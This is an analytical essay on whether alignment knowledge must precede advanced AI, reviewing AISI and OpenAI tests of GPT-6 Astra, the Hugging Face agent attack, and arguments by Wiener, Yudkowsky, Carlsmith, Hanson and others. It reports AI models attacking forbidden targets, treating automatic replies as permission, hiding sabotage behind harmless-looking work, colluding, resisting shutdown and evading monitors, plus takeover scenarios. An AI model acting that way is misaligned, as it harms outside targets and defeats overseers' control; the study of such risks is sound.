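Astra took the most severe out-of-scope action in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ran out of budget while the model was still working towards the action, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

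We can't predict the next model's rate from the rates so far of 0%, 6.3% and 29.2%. If the rate rises by as many percentage points as it did between the last two models, the next model will be at 52%. If the odds multiply by the same factor as they did between those two, it will be at 72%. The data don't favour either result over the other, or over a fall.

The models also differ in their ability to break the rules, not just their willingness, and a model needs both to complete the action. To take invented figures, AISI's results would be the same if both models attempted the action in 35% of runs, but Sol succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%. Astra is certainly the better hacker: Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it did substantially better than Sol on easy, medium and hard security challenges, though neither could solve any in the top category. Everitt and colleagues'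 approach, which compares what a model does with what it is able to do, would help separate willingness from ability.

Astra also said more often than the older models that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes to justify going out of scope. Souly and colleagues therefore can't confidently say how much of the increase reflects a change in how the model would treat real targets. They still find its conduct worrying, partly because it sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier called real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also false. For example, it dismissed a 64-character string as fake on the grounds that the string had only 63 characters.

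Results from an earlier version of the same evaluation add to the uncertainty. In the results AISI supplied for Astra's system card, the model went out of scope in this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the published rate was 29.2%. If Astra had attacked only because it could tell the simulation wasn't real, we would expect greater realism to lower the rate. The increase is only weak evidence against that explanation, because AISI may have changed other things between the versions. Even so, revising the test raised Astra's rate by 17 percentage points, which is not much less than the 23-point difference between Astra and Sol.

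Most other comparisons of the two models point the opposite way:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted, forbidden target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | OpenAI |
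| Falsified labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research |
| Took the most severe out-of-scope action in a simulated hacking test | 6.3% | 29.2% | AISI |

The top and bottom rows are hard to reconcile, because both tests gave the models nearly hopeless hacking tasks and a forbidden way out. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face incident. It did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind, but penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned from this not to tamper with test machinery, without learning the same restraint towards outsiders. That would be goal misgeneralisation of the kind seen in CoinRun. Another possible explanation is that Astra found one of the set-ups more convincing. Moving the same forbidden target from inside the test machinery to the simulated internet, while changing nothing else, could help to decide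 between these explanations.

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, which is probably right for everyday use. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* says that Astra is much safer than Sol for practical purposes, but that nobody can be confident about its deeper alignment because it recognises tests so often and is so good at evading monitors. The later models don't fit a simple trend. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within scope, and GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

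### Whether tendencies can be tracked across generations

People who expect stronger systems to surprise their developers can cite several sudden changes. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and gave some models a record in which sabotage was already under way. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning disagreed with its visible actions in 65% of cases. For example, it planned sabotage but presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

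In the ten scenarios that most often led Astra out of scope, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. The only reply was an automatic message telling the model to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. A tester who had studied only the older models would have had no reason to check how a model interprets an automatic reply.

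New abilities also give AI systems new ways to pursue goals. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI later built with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. The test had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI had also told the models to break in, so the result is evidence about how they pursue a given goal, but not about which goals they would choose.

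There is also good evidence for the view that change will be gradual. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested on hacking tasks cheated or tried to cheat at least some of the time. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the task's goal. The rate for Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Astra's behaviour in September was a more serious form of this cheating. AISI found it by building scenarios from past incidents, and concluded that such incidents are a valuable guide to what later models may do. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in its coding records to models being too eager to finish the task and interpreting their permissions too broadly. Investigators had found the same habits behind earlier incidents.

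Days after AISI published its report on cheating, it discovered that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI already knew about the habit, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes it as saying that the "extent and severity" of these actions went beyond what its testers had anticipated.

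On this evidence, the models' goals have changed less than their methods. Recent models from both companies have broken rules mainly to complete a task or pass a test, and it is reasonable to expect the same of their successors. A company can't expect to list the methods in advance, which favors limits that don't depend on the method, such as removing network access altogether, over rules against particular actions. Explicit instructions help less than one might hope. When Souly and colleagues added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra still took the most severe action in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

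Even a tendency that changes slowly may become harder to follow if the tools used to detect it stop working. Astra's reasoning differed enough from that of earlier models that AISI's tools sometimes missed its remarks about being in a simulation, and the researchers had to develop better ones. If a tool misses more of a behaviour in each generation, the behaviour can appear to decline while it is becoming more common. When OpenAI launched Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

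A company that wants to rely on models changing gradually could test that assumption by recording, before each new model is ready, how often it expects the model to fail a fixed set of tests, and then checking the forecast. A run of accurate forecasts would be better evidence than any comparison made afterwards, but the run would have to be long. By Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the next forecast fails after $n$ successes is $1/(n+2)$. That is 20% after three successes and still about 6% after 14. Requiring 14 successes would be too strict for most releases, because not every failed forecast would mean a dangerous model, but no developer has 14 comparable generations to look back on.

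Developers can collect forecasts faster by making them for smaller models of the same design, and for several points within one training run. Wrong forecasts also do the least harm there, which matters more if, as some people argue, developers would get no second chance after the first serious failure of a much stronger system. Such forecasts can't cover an ability that appears only in the full-sized model. To find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, testers need methods that don't start from past incidents, and AISI calls this an urgent and open technical question.

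## Arguments that the knowledge must come first

A developer with unlimited time could build a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, forecast how each would fail, and build nothing dangerous until a long run of forecasts had come true. Critics of this approach give four reasons to think that developers won't have the time. Machines may act faster than people can understand them, the first serious failure may be impossible to recover from, societies come to depend on a technology before they know its effects, and AI's capabilities may grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. People often treat these as a single argument, although each implies a different deadline.

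### Criticism that arrives too late

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

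His counterexample was checkers programs. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review old games, and changes its weights to those that best separate wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer couldn't foresee its tactics, despite having chosen every factor it considered.

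Wiener's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can act faster than people can work out what it is doing, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.
2. People can prevent a harm only if they see it coming while they can still act.
3. So people's understanding of a machine has to develop "pari passu", or at an equal pace, with its performance.

He acknowledged that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but that understanding is of little use if it comes years after the machine has finished.

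In Wiener's best-known example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes bottles that nobody will buy, and he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off, but that didn't help him because he didn't know when to do it. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but send back no signals about their position, so the patient can't stand up.

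Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000. An owner who checks the warehouse every week finds at most 280,000 unsold bottles, while one who checks every 180 days may find 7.2 million. The loss is the rate at which things go wrong multiplied by the delay before anyone notices. If unsold stock builds up ten times as fast, the owner has to check ten times as often to keep the loss the same.

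The delay can be long with AI agents. METR's investigators still had limited confidence in their explanation of the attack on Hugging Face a month after the first public account of it.

One answer to Wiener is that the owner doesn't need to understand the factory. He could fit a device that stops production when the warehouse holds a million bottles, and it would work at the machine's speed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers of this kind for AI. But such a device works only if someone knows what it should measure. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Its makers would train it on war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even as the country was destroyed. A circuit breaker for this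 machine would have to detect a difference that the people who wrote the rules had missed.

Circuit breakers therefore deal with harms that somebody can specify in advance, and Wiener's demand still applies to other harms. He applied it most strictly to machines that act too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene. He wrote that people who use such machines had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

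### No second try

The bankrupt factory owner can at least program his next factory better. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are concerned with a failure that leaves nobody to learn from it. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts their main claim, people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The part of their case that concerns knowledge can be set out in four steps:

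1. At some point, a developer will build an AI that could take control of the world if it tried.
2. If it did, nobody could correct the mistake and try again.
3. Until then, developers can safely test only AIs that couldn't take control, and these may behave differently for that very reason.
4. So the developer has to know beforehand that the AI won't try, and has to infer this from AIs that never had the option.

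Premise 3 separates this argument from ordinary caution. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when an intelligent borrower can work out which sum is worth stealing. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes a similar argument, with the further claim that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have strong predictive theories, but that no such theories exist for AI.

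Yudkowsky's main examples are space probes. In 1993 NASA lost contact with the \$813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it could not reproduce such a long weightless flight on the ground. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space.

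The Viking 1 lander is the more instructive case for control, because its engineers had planned for mistakes and could send it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander never received another instruction. An AI developer would have the same problem if a round of retraining made a model resist further retraining.

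Joe Carlsmith thinks that talk of a single try can mislead. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, he points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, they would die and couldn't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the water almost certainly isn't poisoned. He adds that people sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by learning enough from similar but safer attempts.

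Irreversibility raises $L$, the loss if a system turns out to be unsafe, but doesn't change $p$, the probability that it is unsafe. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the threshold for proceeding falls to about one in a million. A developer would then need extremely good evidence that the system is safe. But to show that the danger is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about what AIs will want.

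### Whether strange motives would be fatal

They argue separately that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would most want is worthless to people, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would get what it most wanted. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts much of this for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. He agrees that even slightly wrong values would be disastrous in such an AI. But he thinks developers should instead build one that follows instructions and refuses to seek power in ways nobody authorised.

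Whether an AI has a reason to resist shutdown depends on whether it judges outcomes or actions. An agent that wants to minimise its lies will tell one today to avoid telling five tomorrow, whereas an agent that refuses to lie won't. Likewise, an AI that wants to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't follow any afterwards. An AI that judges only whether its next action follows its instructions doesn't have that reason.

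An AI of the second kind could be safe even if its motives were odd. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which looks exactly like honesty in training and tests but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI would cause a catastrophe only if it met one of those cases in practice and then did something catastrophic, not just peculiar. He compares it to software that recognises cats in photographs. The software doesn't see cats as people do, since it makes mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but it is reliable enough for real use. In his view, the book moves too quickly from claiming that an AI's motives won't carry over perfectly to every situation to claiming that they will lead to disaster in the ones that matter.

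Schmonesty is a case of goal misgeneralisation, like the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right. The comparison with software that sorts photographs has a weakness, because that software has no reason to look for pictures that expose its errors, while an AI with a long task may well have a reason to look for actions that its prohibitions fail to cover. For example, an AI that won't lie may find a way to mislead people without saying anything false. Carlsmith treats this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach.

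Developers must also decide how much weight to give a prohibition. If the weight is limited, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. If the prohibition is absolute, the AI may refuse to send a routine e-mail because there is one chance in a million that somebody will misread it. Carlsmith guesses that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that developers will have to find a balance.

He also concedes that strange motives will be harder for people to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down power. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research but could not easily take over. On his view, developers need to know less, but they still need to know it in time. They do not have to prove that an AI's values are exactly right, but they must show that it would stay within its authorisation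 in the situations it will meet. OpenAI's and AISI's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra support opposite answers to that narrower question.

### Whether small failures teach enough

Other critics of the one-try argument expect developers to learn from smaller failures as they deploy stronger systems step by step. The discussion below *Irretrievability* includes several statements of this view. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers chances to correct them. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests after OpenAI had penalised cheating in training, which gives this view some support.

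Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people can learn from smaller failures, but he questions whether they will learn enough. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that applied the lessons of the First World War. Its generals expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through too fast for that. They arrived one battalion at a time, but France had too little time between battalions to redesign its defences.

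One commenter uses control theory to describe the problem as a system that drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. This applies Wiener's argument to a whole industry. If developers need a year to understand and fix a new kind of failure, and they release a much stronger model every four months, they will have released three more models by the time the first fix is ready. If they need only a month, gradual deployment gives them real practice. The two sides mostly disagree about these rates and about how well lessons from a weaker model apply to a stronger one. Historical analogies can't settle either question.

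Carlsmith adds that a first critical try of the most familiar kind may never come. He distinguishes four situations:

| Who could take control | How hard this is to prevent |
|---|---|
| One AI, acting alone | People might manage it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several AIs that coordinate | Harder, because people may need powerful AIs to restrain a powerful AI, and the restrainers could join it |
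| Several AIs that seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because cutting their communications isn't enough: a war, say, could tempt them all at once |
| Several AIs that seek power separately over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

He thinks people should work to rule out the first situation. The second seems more plausible than it once did, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had set up their own message board without permission.

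Getting through one critical try wouldn't end the risk, because developers might go on to build something stronger. If every generation carried an independent 2% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 20 generations would be 33%. If the chance started at 2% and halved with each generation, the total would never reach 4%. A fixed standard of knowledge, however high, is therefore not enough for a long series of ever stronger systems.

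### Easy to change, hard to foresee

The failures described so far involve a machine that acts too fast or irreversibly. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma that arises even with slow and harmless-looking technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people don't know enough about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, because those effects appear only once it is in wide use. By then they know what controls they want, but the businesses and users who have come to rely on the technology resist those controls.

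An AI model also becomes harder to change over time. During training, the developer can change which behavior is rewarded for little more than the cost of another run. A year after release, other companies may have built products on the model and investors may be counting on the revenue, so the same change would disrupt products and income that people rely on. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can make the change to every copy.

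Collingridge's dilemma supports the case for early knowledge, since a fact about a model is most useful while its developer can still easily act on it. It also explains why such facts are scarce early on, because much of the evidence comes from use. A developer that refused to release a model until it knew how the public would use it would never release anything.

Governments face a version of this dilemma that the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for better evidence, they may leave society unprotected. Waiting is also riskier than it looks because, as Collingridge argued, entrenchment reduces the power to act while the evidence grows. Suppose a government's chance of choosing the right rule rises from 60% today to 90% next year,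 but its chance of being able to enforce the rule falls from 90% to 50%. The right rule then has a 54% chance of taking effect if the government acts now and a 45% chance if it waits. Waiting would be better if the chance of enforcement next year were above 60%.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the record of industrial democracies over forty years as a remarkable success, which is better than the dilemma suggests. One reason is that many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. Even a novel engine emits known chemicals, which regulators can limit without understanding the engine. But countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and this counts as a success only because the pollution happened to leave them time to catch up.

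Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded differently. Engineers couldn't fully calculate the risks of such complex systems, so they built in several independent layers of protection and kept close track of minor failures. Competent organisations ran the systems, and nuclear power had a fairly small number of sites, while aircraft had very standard designs. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its radiation is projected to cause no deaths.

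AI shares only some of these advantages. According to the article, risks are hardest to manage when their causes are newly discovered, when they depend on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. All three conditions apply to systems whose goals nobody wrote down and whose uses keep changing. But a few companies train the strongest models, so they could build in precautions as reactor engineers did, at least until somebody publishes the weights. The good record of reactors therefore supports taking precautions when full knowledge is lacking, but gives little support for proceeding without either.

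The article also gives a reason to expect people to misuse whatever knowledge they have. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters studied resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear. They argued that political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range of estimates, and so towards overfishing. If an AI company's threshold were 6.7% and its experts put the chance of a dangerous hidden aim between 2% and 20%, the company would feel the same pressure to favour the experts who said 2%. Research that narrowed the range would limit how far this pressure could skew the company's decision.

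### A race with dates

In April 2025, Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Because these systems would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy, he called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He hoped for a reliable way to scan models for problems, but estimated that it might take 5 to 10 years, until 2030 or 2035. It follows that either interpretability research has to speed up or developers have to delay the most powerful systems.

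Amodei also set Anthropic a nearer target of having interpretability reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. How useful this would be depends on what "most" means. By the earlier arithmetic, checks that find 60% of dangerous hidden aims could justify an ordinary release, but a company that wanted to publish the weights would need checks that find nearly all of them. A tool could therefore meet Amodei's target without being good enough to justify publishing the weights.

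Besides more research, he proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He opposed requiring scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, which he believed could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability. That might not be enough on his own dates, since the gap would be three years if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the scan in 2030. The lead would matter more if the scan came early or a partial one were good enough.

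One objection is that Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, and it could stop if he finds this ignorance unacceptable. He answers that nobody can stop the technology's progress, though people can steer it, and that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, their rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to put its largest planned training run on hold and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra partly tested this claim. It showed that a leading company can delay for weeks or months while its competitors carry on. A delay long enough to close a gap of several years would need agreement between companies, and probably between governments.

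The evidence so far doesn't suggest interpretability will comfortably meet the 2027 target. The interpretability tools in AuditBench helped only modestly at best, and Anthropic still relies on other evidence alongside its internal analyses. But a stronger investigator might do much better with the same tools, and AI systems might speed up the research.

### Human-level capability or irreversible power

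None of the four arguments alone shows that the knowledge must exist before AI reaches human-level capability. Wiener's deadline depends on how fast a machine acts and whether people can undo what it does. It can come long before human-level capability, as it did for his bottle factory, and may never come for a human-level system that drafts reports for a person to check. Collingridge's deadline comes when people start to depend on a technology, which may happen before or after the technology matches human abilities.

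Yudkowsky's argument concerns the first system, or group of systems, that could permanently take control. He had already written of the "first really dangerous try" in *AGI Ruin*, and a system can match people at most intellectual work without being dangerous in that sense. Amodei does tie his deadline to a level of capability, one above human level. But his reasons concern how autonomous such systems would be and how much would depend on them, and companies and governments can partly decide both.

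Moving the deadline back to human level requires the further premise that human-level systems would soon lead to something people couldn't control. *The Problem* asserts that systems with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. If "quickly" means a few months, developers would have almost no time to study human-level systems before they faced stronger ones, so the two deadlines would practically coincide. If it means ten years, developers could learn a great deal from human-level systems kept under tight restrictions.

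Another reason to finish early is that people won't necessarily know when a first critical try is taking place, as Carlsmith warns. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and together they might hold power that no single copy has. Testing one copy wouldn't reveal this. A company that can't tell when AI systems gain irreversible power needs an earlier deadline that it can recognise. Human-level capability is a poor deadline because AI's abilities are so uneven that people will disagree about whether it has arrived. The company could instead tie the deadline to a decision it makes itself, such as giving a system unrestricted network access, letting it work on its own successors or putting it in charge of the safeguards.

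## Arguments that the knowledge can come later

In April 1972 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote to his fellow researcher Donald Michie about a planned conference. He thought programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, perhaps in five hundred years and perhaps in only five. But he wrote that the policy on how people should use them "can wait till we know more about it", because people who understood AI well enough to produce it would also know much more about the consequences of each policy, and could even ask the machine.

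McCarthy added that a lot depended on how people built it. He favoured working out the nature of intelligence and programming computers accordingly, and he thought this was the most likely route. He thought the alternative, a system that improved itself without anybody understanding the improvements, might be dangerous without precautions. For example, a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might do so more easily by controlling the designer than by pleasing him. McCarthy considered the attempts of his own day too primitive to be a threat.

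Today's models are much closer to the system McCarthy warned about. Researchers have to work out after training what a model has learned. Reinforcement learning is a kind of reward button, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The match isn't exact, since people still decide what to train and when. But developers have built very capable systems without understanding them. Amodei called this ignorance unacceptable, and it means McCarthy's main reason for waiting no longer applies.

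He was right that later researchers would have better evidence. Nobody in 1972 could have trained a probe on a language model or planted a hidden goal in one. Ten years of studying the goals of chess programs would have taught people little about GPT-6 Astra.

### When waiting pays

In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the George Mason University economist made a more general case for waiting. He argued that researchers will know more later about how AI systems work and how people use them, and that money saved now will pay for more research then. As an example, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They couldn't have studied either problem usefully, and training experts in it would have been silly.

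Hanson makes an exception for the case where an AI might suddenly become too powerful to influence, at a date nobody can predict. People can then act only before it happens, so they have to start at once. He thinks this case is less likely than many people believe, because most innovation consists of many small improvements and few large ones.

His reasoning can be put as a rough formula. Suppose a funder can pay for research now or invest the money and pay for it later. By then the money has grown by a factor $g$, and each dollar buys $k$ times as much progress. Let $q$ be the chance that the later research is finished before somebody has to make the decision it was meant to inform. If research begun now would certainly be in time, waiting is better when

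$$g\,k\,q>1.$$

With $g=1.5$, $k=4$ and $q=0.5$, the left side is 3, and the funder should wait. If $q$ is 0.1, the left side is 0.6, and the funder should start now. Hanson thought $q$ was high, partly because he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. People who expect a sudden takeover think $q$ is close to zero.

In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Wei Dai replied to Hanson that the case for starting early doesn't depend on a sudden takeover by one AI. Making an AI share human values may be costly, so if the first human-level systems don't share them, safer ones may never catch up. AIs might also take over the economy at a pace that seems slow to them but leaves people little time to respond. And by the time everybody has learned from human-level systems that the problem is hard, much stronger systems may be only a short time away.

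Hanson answered in the comments that waiting still makes sense if there will be warning, more resources and better tools. Dai objected that the formula's $g$ doesn't apply to people, since researchers can't save up their working hours, and funders may not find enough qualified people to hire later. Another commenter doubted that a late rush of spending could replace time at all, because fifty Einsteins wouldn't have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast.

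In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson adds that competition limits the harm a powerful organisation can do. Armies restrain one another, and workers can leave a bad employer. He expects AIs to face AI competitors, and people to have AI advisers. This protection depends on the AIs competing, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated.

Hanson told AI Impacts that people should usually wait to work on a problem until it appears "in a substantial form". By that standard, many questions about goals no longer need to wait, because models have interfered with their own shutdown and agents have knowingly broken into another company's systems. Hanson also thinks that work on future problems is most useful when it deals with concrete designs, which researchers now have.

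His argument still has some force for systems that don't exist yet, because early research may study the wrong thing. AISI's older tools sometimes failed on Astra. But the scenarios AISI based on earlier incidents exposed Astra's attacks, so work on one generation of systems can help with the next.

### Leaving questions for AI to answer

McCarthy's idea of asking the machine is now a serious research strategy. Forethought, a group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, argues that people should concentrate on questions they need answered before AI can do much of the research. There are more questions about AI strategy than people to study them, and AI may eventually increase research capacity enormously. Forethought uses a hundredfold increase as its marker and guesses that it is about five years away, though perhaps as little as 1.5 or as much as 15.

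If the work could be divided perfectly, a hundredfold increase in research effort would reduce a year of research to less than four days. Finding an answer now would then have almost no benefit, unless somebody needed it in the meantime or it brought useful AI help sooner. Forethought would therefore postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligence and nearly all of the work on how to divide up outer space.

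It would not postpone the study of present systems. Its list of timely questions includes whether AIs might seek power before they are superintelligent, how to make sure that early AI systems help with research instead of producing convincing rubbish, and how current AIs reason and behave, because understanding this early makes later work easier. A company that must decide this month whether to give a model network access can't use an answer that arrives in five years, but it can leave open whether a superintelligence would need exactly the right values.

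The strategy could fail if AIs became dangerous before they became good at the research that would make them safe. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows which will happen first, and recommends a low-effort first attempt even at questions that can wait.

### What AI researchers can do so far

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could train ten known faults out of other models. The faults included deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed one of its own, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their results and tried again.

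Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0, where an ordinary average would give 60%. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and they forbade the agents to copy a stronger model's behaviour.

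The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models also generally behaved better in Petri's longer audit conversations.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about \$4 an hour, compared with \$150 for a human researcher.

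The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical scoring error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high by luck. A fairer human baseline would let people run experiments and try again.

Another of their experiments is closer to the future that Forethought has in mind. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. This comparison somewhat overstates Sonnet 5's success, because it could try more than 50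 solutions on the same audit used for the final score.

Training can also remove a fault from a model without revealing what goal the model pursues. For example, a method can lower a model's deception score without anybody learning why the model deceived people. The audit that produced the score then becomes weaker evidence about that model, because training may have removed only the deception that the audit could detect. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on a fault until somebody can measure it.

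AI agents did much worse on research without a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is fairly close to the study of goals. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, \$3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

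Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. Their initial hypotheses were sensible and similar to those of the original researchers, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small datasets. In the persona study, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five.

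The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have reconsidered the approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

After a few signals inside a model failed to detect changed data, an agent concluded that no internal signal could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The same mistake would be particularly dangerous in an audit, where an agent might run a few unsuccessful searches for hidden aims and report that the model had none.

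Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had already argued that AI will change the world gradually, so the result suits their view. But the papers were poor enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made nearly all the same mistakes, and they plan to test newer models. For now, the two studies suggest that AI can speed up work on faults people can already measure, but is much less useful for deciding what to measure or what a result means.

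### Trusting the AI researcher

An AI that studies other systems' goals may have a hidden aim of its own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next isn't scheming. Agent 0 helps assess Agent 1, Agent 1 helps assess Agent 2, and so on. If Agent 0 is scheming, it can sabotage the research, and every later assessment may be wrong. People therefore have to establish that Agent 0 is safe without relying on its own claims, which requires some of the knowledge the plan was supposed to supply.

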